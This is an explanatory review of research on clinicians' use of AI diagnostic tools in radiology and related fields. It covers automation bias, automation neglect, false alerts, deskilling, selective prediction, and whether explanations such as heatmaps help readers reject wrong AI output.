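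Whether people and AI do better together depends on which is more accurate alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

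This is discouraging for radiology, where hospitals most want an AI that is better than their readers. When the AI was the stronger partner in the 2024 analysis, people typically improved a good deal with its help (g = 0.74), but the readers in the chest X-ray experiment did not improve even on their own unaided performance.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2026 that results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task. This supports Agarwal and colleagues' advice in a general way, but it is an association that could arise because better-designed experiments divided the work more often. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

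### What radiologists do with opaque tools in hospitals

Clinicians in a hospital can dismiss an AI's output without considering it, whereas those in an experiment have to state a probability after seeing it. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines three departments of a large American hospital where radiologists used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones.

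In all three departments, the tools initially made the radiologists less certain, because the AI's results often differed from their first judgment and came without reasons that could help them resolve the disagreement. Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the results in their final decisions. They took the time to work out how an AI result might relate to what they had seen, and sometimes changed their minds. In the other two departments, the radiologists usually ignored the AI or accepted its result without much reflection.

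The lung radiologists show that people can work thoughtfully with an opaque tool, but it took them considerable time, and they were already overstretched. The departments also dealt with different diseases and had different tools and routines, so we can't tell from the study why only one of them made the effort. In the breast and bone-age departments, a record that a radiologist had seen the AI's output would have been poor evidence that she had considered it.

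*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) is a later and much larger study of one AI tool. It covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists in an American hospital system read for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed an orange alert and a heatmap of the suspicious area.

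Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. In the first year they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or become used to accepting them, which would be automation bias. It is impossible to tell which from agreement rates alone, because the researchers did not have an independent verdict on each scan.

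The rates also can't measure how much the AI influenced anyone, because a radiologist who agrees with an alert may have been about to report the clot anyway. Patient death rates stayed roughly the same after the hospitals introduced the tool, but a small benefit or harm could be hard to detect in those rates.

After five years of AI use, some radiologists still rejected half of the alerts while others accepted nearly all of them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert, a rough sign of attention. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the clots the AI flagged. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely did so and among those who did so for nearly half. The researchers suggest that some radiologists were bypassing the alerts and others were examining them critically. A hospital could not distinguish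 these two groups by their rates of disagreement alone.

Follow-up scans provide a little evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected, both found no clot in 54% of the later scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Where the radiologist had rejected an AI alert, none of the later scans produced the same disagreement. Doctors repeat scans on patients they are worried about, so these cases are weak evidence about the other patients.

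### False alerts and the accuracy paradox

Radiologists may also discount an AI tool because the disease is rare and most alerts are false, which Del Gaizo and colleagues call the "accuracy paradox". In their survey of 65 radiologists, only 21 agreed that the tool correctly identified most cases of bleeding in the brain, and only 7 agreed that it made them faster. A third thought the time they spent on false alerts outweighed the tool's benefits.

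In free-text comments, 22 of the 65 respondents complained about false alerts, which they often blamed on calcium deposits or flaws in the image. Radiologists who specialised in the brain and nervous system seemed to mind most, with 12 of the 23 thinking that the false alerts outweighed the benefits, compared with 10 of the other 42 respondents. These specialists may need less help to find a bleed, so the alerts may not help them enough to make up for the time lost to false ones. Twenty respondents said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions, while only 4 said they looked less carefully after a negative result. The true number who look less carefully could be higher, because people may not notice or admit it.

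Rejecting most of an AI's alerts can be reasonable, so a high rejection rate is not in itself a sign of automation neglect. Suppose 2% of scans show bleeding, and the AI has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. By the same arithmetic as for the mammograms, 72% of its alerts are false, so a radiologist would be right to dismiss most of them after a careful look.

Radiologists would be wrong to treat every alert with the same scepticism. An alert from this AI is 19 times as likely when there is bleeding as when there is not. If a radiologist has already seen something odd and puts the chance of bleeding at 20%, an independent alert should raise it to 83%. If she instead reasons that only 28% of alerts are correct, she will barely change her mind. But the 28% figure reflects the low rate of bleeding among all patients, and she already has reason to suspect bleeding in this one.

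Nobody has shown that false alerts cause automation neglect in this way. They can't be the main reason for it in the chest X-ray experiment, where the findings were more common and the readers had little experience with the tool. But the example shows a risk in Bernstein and colleagues' proposal to display the false discovery rate beside each score. A radiologist who already suspects disease might wrongly treat that rate as her patient's chance of being healthy.

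## What happens when the score is wrong?

Unlike automation neglect, which leads readers to underuse correct scores, automation bias leads them to accept a model's mistakes. Researchers usually measure automation bias by showing readers output that the researchers know is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS. On this standard scale, categories 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer.

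The researchers chose the category that the radiologists saw next to each mammogram, but presented it as an AI's suggestion. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The software also displayed a heatmap, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
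|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists in the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, yet they chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high.

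These figures probably overstate the harm a real system would do. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the 12 images unaided, and some of the gap may exist because those images were harder to rate. The study also required the exact category, so a rating of 1 instead of 2 counted as an error even though both mean benign.

The AI's error rate was also unusually high. It was wrong on 30% of the 40 test images, whereas Google's mammography system misclassified about 6% of women when judged on the cancers found at that round of screening. At a 30% error rate, the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy would be about 62%. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 6% of the time, their accuracy would be about 76%. But people may trust an AI more when it is rarely wrong, and then catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

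### When real software misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided some of these problems by using real mistakes by a commercial Lunit product. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose the mammograms to include 14 with cancers the AI had missed and 14 from healthy women that it had marked as suspicious.

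The median reader detected 71% (10) of the 14 cancers the AI had missed when reading without it, but only 39% (between 5 and 6) when reading with it. Readers did better with the AI on the women it had wrongly marked, clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they read it unaided. Only two did so with the AI, although it had put three marks on the images. The AI scored those marks 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

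Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on the mammograms with missed cancers when they had the AI, at 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. In the opinion article *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, attributes the missed cancers to this change. The change alone seems too small to explain a drop of nearly half. Readers may also have seen the cancers and decided they were harmless because the AI had not marked them.

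An AI can also improve a radiologist's search when it is right. In a 2025 experiment described in RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women. They spent more time looking at real lesions and were more accurate when they had AI support.

Taib and colleagues' study was small. The readers always used the AI second and had little experience of reading with it, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) notes. The 14 missed cancers made up 23% of the test set, whereas such cancers are very rare in screening. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, the AI cleared 6 who had cancer. If a single reader's sensitivity for those 6 fell from 71% to 39%, she would miss about two more cancers. In MASAI, about 14 more cancers per 10,000 women were detected in the AI group than in the comparison group, and that difference already accounts for any cancers that readers missed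 because the AI had reassured them. Automation bias can therefore be strong on individual scans even when the AI improves a programme's overall results.

### How far does experience protect readers?

The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did better than the others but still made many errors. Two later studies found that experience gave much stronger protection.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine readers on 20 scans of the arteries in the brain. The readers were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. A commercial AI had raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. Each reader saw every scan with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. When they had the AI, they looked at its marks before the original images.

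When reading without the AI, the three least experienced readers, all trainees, were certain that there was no aneurysm in 63.3% of the places the AI wrongly marked. When they saw the AI's false alarms, this fell to 23.3%, and they recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of these findings instead of 9. The three specialists in brain imaging were certain that there was no aneurysm in 63.3% of these places both with and without the AI.

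The trainees also gained more from the AI. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though that drop could be due to chance. A hospital that withheld the AI from trainees to protect them from false alarms would also lose the gain in sensitivity.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar pattern among 20 radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty. The residents judged 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either about right or badly wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents in their fourth or fifth year, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

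The residents were probably almost immune to wrong advice because they read written descriptions of the findings instead of images. Their four or five years of training are an unlikely explanation, since wrong advice sways even radiologists with more than 15 years' experience. Someone who knows what an irregular mass implies can work out the next step from the text and see that a low risk estimate doesn't fit. A radiologist looking at a mammogram first has to decide whether the mass is irregular, and the AI's suggestion can influence that judgment.

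Residents who chose the correct BI-RADS category did not always make the right decision about what to do next. When the AI's estimate was wrong, 19.4% of the residents who still chose the correct category recommended the next step that the estimate implied.

The type of error also matters. Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms, many of them caused by normal loops or branches of an artery, which a specialist can recognise by looking at the marked place. When an AI misses a cancer, it gives the reader no particular place to check, and the experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study did much worse on such cases. Many of Kim and colleagues' readers worried little about misses because they assumed that the manufacturer had designed the software to catch nearly everything. Experience may therefore protect readers better from false alarms than from false reassurance, but no single experiment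 has compared the two across levels of experience.

Teaching doctors about AI is not a reliable substitute for experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### How can readers give the AI both too much weight and too little?

These results seem to conflict with the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's evidence. A study of pathologists helps explain how both findings can be true.

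In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with an estimate from a real AI. The researchers were looking for automation bias and for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. They found that the final estimate was roughly a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 0.55 on the expert's earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. When the experts had only 10 seconds per image, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

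The best combination of two independent, equally accurate estimates gives each a weight of 0.5, so a weight of 0.44 is not in itself a mistake. The AI also reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

A wrong score can do harm when a decision depends on which side of a threshold an estimate falls. Laboratories need about 25% tumour cells for a common type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), an expert moved from the correct side of 25% to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 others, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The 7% may slightly overstate the AI's influence, because people's visual estimates vary between sessions even without advice. But the 560 estimates include many cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so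 the rate is higher among cases in which it was wrong.

Suppose an expert estimates 30%, an AI estimates 10%, and she gives the AI's estimate 44% of the weight, settling on about 21%. She cannot tell whether the AI is right, so she gives it the same weight either way. If the true figure is 30%, that weight is too high and moves her across the threshold in the wrong direction. If the true figure is 10%, the weight is too low and leaves her estimate 11 points too high.

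Experiments on automation bias look only at cases in which the AI is wrong, where any weight readers give its score is too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the average weight readers gave the score across all cases, and the AI was reasonably accurate in most of them. Yu and colleagues found harm in the same data, with readers' errors rising sharply on the rare occasions when the AI was far off.

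The experiments also differed in what readers saw. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw a category they could simply adopt, and ten correct suggestions had given them reason to trust the AI. Agarwal and colleagues' readers had to combine a probability with their own judgment. A high error rate alone doesn't explain the severe results in Dratsch and colleagues' study. In a Milan experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers shifted 30% of an AI's ratings by one category. The six breast radiologists who saw them followed the altered advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. They had first read the same mammograms unaided, so the researchers could measure how often the advice changed their minds, whereas Dratsch and colleagues also counted ratings that would have been wrong without any advice.

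### Reading first without the AI

If radiologists can't tell which scores are wrong, a clinic can try to reduce their reliance on them. Pesapane advises radiologists to form an opinion before opening the AI output, and calls this the cheapest protection available.

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, studied residents who worked in this order. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that the ten residents changed their category in only 9.7% of readings after seeing the AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings and rose much more often than it fell. In 83.4% of the cases where only their confidence changed, they attributed the change to trust in the AI rather than something they noticed on looking again. A confident final report may therefore partly reflect the AI's agreement, even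 when the reader recorded her category beforehand.

In Berger and colleagues' data, people's reluctance to change their minds protected them from wrong advice but also led most of them to reject correct advice. An unaided first reading could therefore reduce automation bias but increase automation neglect. The experiments described here don't show which effect is larger, because none randomly assigned some readers to record an opinion first and others to see the AI's advice straight away.

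Reading the scan without the AI first also takes time. In Kim and colleagues' study, readers looked at the AI's marks first and averaged 136 seconds per scan, compared with 179 seconds without the AI. A clinic that required a full unaided reading would lose most or all of the time saved.

### Keeping or deleting the AI's output

A radiologist may also follow a wrong score because she fears having to explain why she rejected it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this by changing what radiologists believed about the patient's file. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan to check for a possible lung lesion. In three sessions, they also saw a "normal" or "abnormal" label from a supposed AI. The researchers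 had chosen these labels and made 12 of them wrong.

In one AI session, the radiologists were told that the hospital would not save the AI's result, whether or not they agreed with it. In the other two, they were told that the hospital would save it, and in one of these the software also drew a box around any suspicious area. The analysis excludes one of the six radiologists, who had guessed part of the study's purpose.

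| | No AI | Result kept | Result deleted | Result kept, with a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, where the AI wrongly said "normal" | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Unnecessary CT scans, where the AI wrongly said "abnormal" | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels did far more harm than the promise of deletion prevented. The promise reduced unnecessary scans by a statistically significant 5.5 percentage points, but that is only about 2 of the 40 readings made by 5 radiologists on 8 X-rays. The reduction in missed cancers could easily be due to chance. The box seemed to help more with missed cancers, but the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the X-rays three times.

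The radiologists also faced no real legal risk, so the experiment may understate how much a permanent record matters. Two readers in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm.

This complicates one of the safeguards Dratsch proposed in the RSNA release, which was to make readers feel accountable for their own decisions. A reader who expects to answer for her judgment may look more carefully. But if she expects to answer for it only when she disagreed with the AI and was wrong, agreeing is safer for her. Deleting the AI's output removes that pressure, but a review panel then can't tell whether the output pointed her toward the correct reading or away from it.

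### Withholding doubtful predictions

Another remedy is selective prediction, in which the system hides output likely to do harm and tells the clinician to decide alone. It is a form of deferral, and most tests of deferral assume that people then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 American hospital clinicians.

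The clinicians treated simulated patients who were struggling to breathe. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause this alone or together, and each needs a different treatment. Every clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, about half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw the AI's scores for all three diseases. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores the researchers had decided to withhold.

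The table covers only the diagnoses whose scores were marked for withholding, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | No AI | All scores shown | Harmful scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error for these patients. Overall accuracy partly recovered, and the remaining gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant.

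The clinicians may have taken the lack of a score for the disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the diseases with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests that familiarity might help. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate these effects.

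A real system would probably be worse at choosing which scores to withhold. The researchers withheld every wrong score because they knew the patients' true diagnoses, and only about 11% of the scores they withheld were correct. A working system can use only its uncertainty estimates, so it would still show wrong scores with low estimated uncertainty.

The result is a warning for systems such as CoDoC, whose developers calculated its benefits from past readings by people who were not told that an AI had deferred to them. It may not fully apply to CoDoC, which hands over a whole case instead of hiding one score among three. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier study of wildlife conservation in which people saw either all of an AI's output for a case or none of it. In that study, deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. A mammography programme could test whether being told about a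 deferral changes readings by giving readers the same images with and without a message that the AI had deferred.

### Do doctors lose skill?

All of these remedies rely on a clinician who can judge the case well without the AI. Regular use of AI might weaken that ability. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

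AI helps doctors find adenomas while it is switched on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software that marks growths on the screen raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had become used to such software and then worked without it. These doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI, but in only 22.4% of patients examined without AI afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth.

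The study compared two periods, so something other than AI could have caused the fall, such as healthier patients or busier doctors in the second period. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal from a single study that does not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have searched less actively without it because they were used to waiting for a mark on the screen, not because they had lost skill. That habit might fade after a few weeks without the software, whereas lost skill would probably need retraining. To tell these apart, researchers would have to keep measuring the same doctors' unaided results, ideally alongside a group that had never used the AI.

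For a clinic that always uses the software, the gain in the randomised trial is larger than the loss Budzyń and colleagues reported. The loss would matter most when the software fails or misses a growth, because the doctor's own search is then the only safeguard. Trainees who learn with AI from the start may never develop the skill to work without it. In an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study, quoted by AuntMinnie, the radiologist Paola Clauser called for particular care in preparing residents and for research on how automation bias affects learning.

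## Do explanations help clinicians rely on the right scores?

A clinic can hide doubtful scores or have readers form an opinion first, but neither approach tells the reader why the AI gave a score. An explanation might help more. If the reader in the invented case knew why the AI had scored the mammogram 0.8, she could recall the woman if the reason was good and dismiss the flag if it was poor. Researchers have tested this idea using heatmaps, marked regions, example images and written reasoning, with mixed results.

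### What counts as success

A useful explanation makes clinicians more likely to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) define appropriate reliance case by case in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. A clinician relies on a model appropriately if she follows it when it is more accurate than she is and ignores it when it is less accurate. Following a less accurate model is over-reliance, and ignoring a more accurate one is under-reliance.

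A clinician who trusts every output more is no better at spotting the wrong ones, yet many studies have measured trust. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* covers seven imaging studies, four of which linked explanations to greater trust. Other studies measure accuracy but don't test the harder task of rejecting wrong advice. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave participants only correct advice.

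An explanation can raise readers' overall accuracy without helping them tell good scores from bad ones. Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and an explanation makes readers 5 percentage points more likely to follow it on every case. Their accuracy rises by 5 points where the AI is right and falls by 5 points where it is wrong, for a net gain of 4 points, even though they now miss more of the AI's errors. To show that an explanation helps readers judge which scores to trust, researchers have to report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

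### What happens when the advice is wrong

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes a 2024 experiment, led by the computer scientists Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, that did report them separately. In it, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians, chosen at random, saw a box around the suspicious area. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the patient's X-ray similar.

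| Explanation | Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | Correct diagnoses when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marked region | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The boxes worked better than the examples when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and physicians got about three quarters of the diagnoses wrong with either explanation. With six of every eight pieces of advice correct, overall accuracy comes to about 75% with boxes and 70% with examples. A hospital choosing between these two displays should therefore prefer the boxes. But every physician saw an explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment whether either display was better than advice alone.

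In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) varied whether clinicians saw an explanation. They used simulated patients who were struggling to breathe, as in their later study of withheld scores. According to Physician's Weekly, each of the 457 clinicians judged two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately given a systematic bias. Some clinicians also saw a heatmap explaining each prediction.

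*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 points above the unaided level with the ordinary model and heatmaps. With the biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not prevent the drop. Yet the heatmaps exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who understood this had good reason to reject the prediction. But a heatmap shows only a location, so she would have had to work out for herself that the model was responding to bone density.

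*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which explanations made no significant difference to radiologists' errors in reading mammograms. The 92 participants gave each breast in 15 mammograms a BI-RADS category, and 8 of the 30 AI suggestions they could consult were wrong. One group had only the suggestions, another could also open a heatmap, and the rest could open both a heatmap and a chart of the features that supposedly mattered, such as the shape and margin of a mass. Across the whole experiment, radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Videos about the strengths or weaknesses of medical AI made no significant difference to their errors either.

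The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they were available, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. The experiment has two important limits. It divided the 92 radiologists among seven groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Also, a senior radiologist, rather than a working model, drew the heatmaps and rated the features.

### A heatmap without a diagnosis

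Real heatmaps from a poor model can make image readers less accurate. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 94 radiographers (the staff who take X-rays), 54 of them students. Each judged three examinations of the arm or hand from a set of 21. They first saw the X-rays alone, then a heatmap, then the AI's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations.

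| What participants had seen | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays alone | 49.2% | 62.3% |
| Heatmap added | 49.2% | 58.8% |
| Diagnosis and confidence added | 62.6% | 57.5% |

The AI's diagnosis improved accuracy when it was right, but the heatmap made no difference. Accuracy fell slightly after each was shown when the AI was wrong. On examinations with a fracture or other abnormality, the heatmap reduced accuracy from about 66% to 58%, a statistically significant fall. But participants saw the heatmap before the AI's diagnosis, so it hinted at where to look rather than explaining a score they already knew. Many also took part on their phones, which are too small for reading the images carefully.

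Trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale among both students and qualified staff. This was a sensible response to a model that was right 57% of the time, but it would count as a failure in a study that measured success by trust.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). One group of radiologists saw an AI score and another saw the same score with a heatmap, which isolated the effect of the explanation. The radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays and made 5,650 assessments in all. Those with heatmaps performed 4.7 percentage points better (95% interval 1.1 to 8.3).

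Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help radiologists both follow correct scores and overrule wrong ones. The overall gain of 4.7 percentage points isn't enough to show that heatmaps did both. Going by its published accuracy, the AI was right about 45 of the 50 images, including 5 of the 7 with lesions. If performance means the average of sensitivity and specificity, radiologists could have gained as much by becoming about 7 percentage points more likely to follow the AI on every image, whether it was right or wrong.

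The team ran a parallel experiment in which workers at a Siemens factory inspected photographs of circuit boards for defects. Heatmaps improved their performance by 7.7 points. The task may suit heatmaps particularly well, because a worker who looks at the right spot can often see that a component is missing. A faint shadow on a lung is harder to judge even after someone has pointed it out.

Explanations in dermatological terms have also helped dermatologists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists judged 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Detailed explanations raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 points over AI advice without explanations. However, explained advice gave dermatologists no advantage over unexplained advice in the data that Berger and colleagues used to test the hybrid confirmation tree.

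An earlier experiment with the same kind of system suggests why trust is a poor guide. The system raised trust and confidence among 116 clinicians, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. But *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that clinicians' trust was only weakly linked to how closely the AI's reasons matched their own. When the clinician and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation was 0.087, so the overlap in reasons accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust.

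In other studies, most of the benefit came from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

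Nicolson and colleagues found the same pattern when ten clinicians estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days unaided and 15.7 days with the model's estimate. When they also saw similar images from the model's training, their error was 14.3 days, a difference well within chance. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which could also be due to chance. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by following it more often.

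The averages hid large differences between clinicians. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including experience, predicted who would. With ten participants, the researchers could have detected only a strong predictor.

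### Checking a claim against the image

Only some explanations give clinicians something to check. If the explanation is "this mass has an irregular edge," a radiologist can look at the edge in the patient's image and disagree. Showing a typical picture of pneumonia may make the diagnosis seem more plausible, but it doesn't identify anything in the patient's own image that the clinician can check.

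Radiologists described a similar contrast in interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of explanations for cancer staging. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions, and their confidence in the AI fell when this exposed an error. Another type followed familiar clinical reasoning and produced the strongest trust, although such reasoning can be reassuring even when it starts from a finding that isn't there.

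The format of a language model's explanation can also affect whether physicians rely on it appropriately. In a randomised experiment with 2,020 assessments, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats for radiology cases. According to HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and more appropriate reliance. A differential diagnosis, which lists the diseases that might explain a finding, made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although doctors use such lists every day.

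One possible reason is that step-by-step reasoning shows the intermediate claims, so a reader can find a step that doesn't fit the image. A list of plausible answers may not show how the evidence favours one of them. Like any written reason, the steps can help even if they don't match the model's actual computation.

Clinicians may not check an explanation even when it gives them something to check. In Prinster and Mahmood's experiment, physicians who saw boxes marking a place they could examine spent about 19 seconds on the advice, compared with about 23 seconds for those who saw examples. They also moved towards the AI's answer faster, whether it was right or wrong. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but 3 of these also reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very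 reassuring or time was short.

Showing the explanation later might encourage more checking. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight specialists who mark brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. The specialists used either an opaque AI or a transparent one that showed its confidence and the signals behind each detection. When they used the AI to review their own completed scoring, the median accuracy of individual detections was about 30% higher with the transparent version than with the opaque one. However, the review took extra time, and most participants preferred to have help from the start. The study is also weak evidence about radiologists, because it was small and involved sleep recordings.

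### Can an explanation vouch for a single case?

In 2021 the medical AI researchers Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanations cannot justify relying on a model's output for an individual patient. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument before replying to it. On this argument, explanations can reveal how a model behaves in general, but a clinician often cannot tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible and has to rely on intuition.

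For example, suppose a heatmap highlights the part of a mammogram where a radiologist sees a suspicious mass. She naturally assumes that the model responded to the mass, but the heatmap shows only the location, so she has supplied the reason herself. If she then treats the heatmap as confirmation that the model reasoned well, she is using her own interpretation as evidence.

A group led by Babic made a related objection in the same year. As quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they said such explanations provide "ersatz understanding", meaning a false impression of knowing how the model works.

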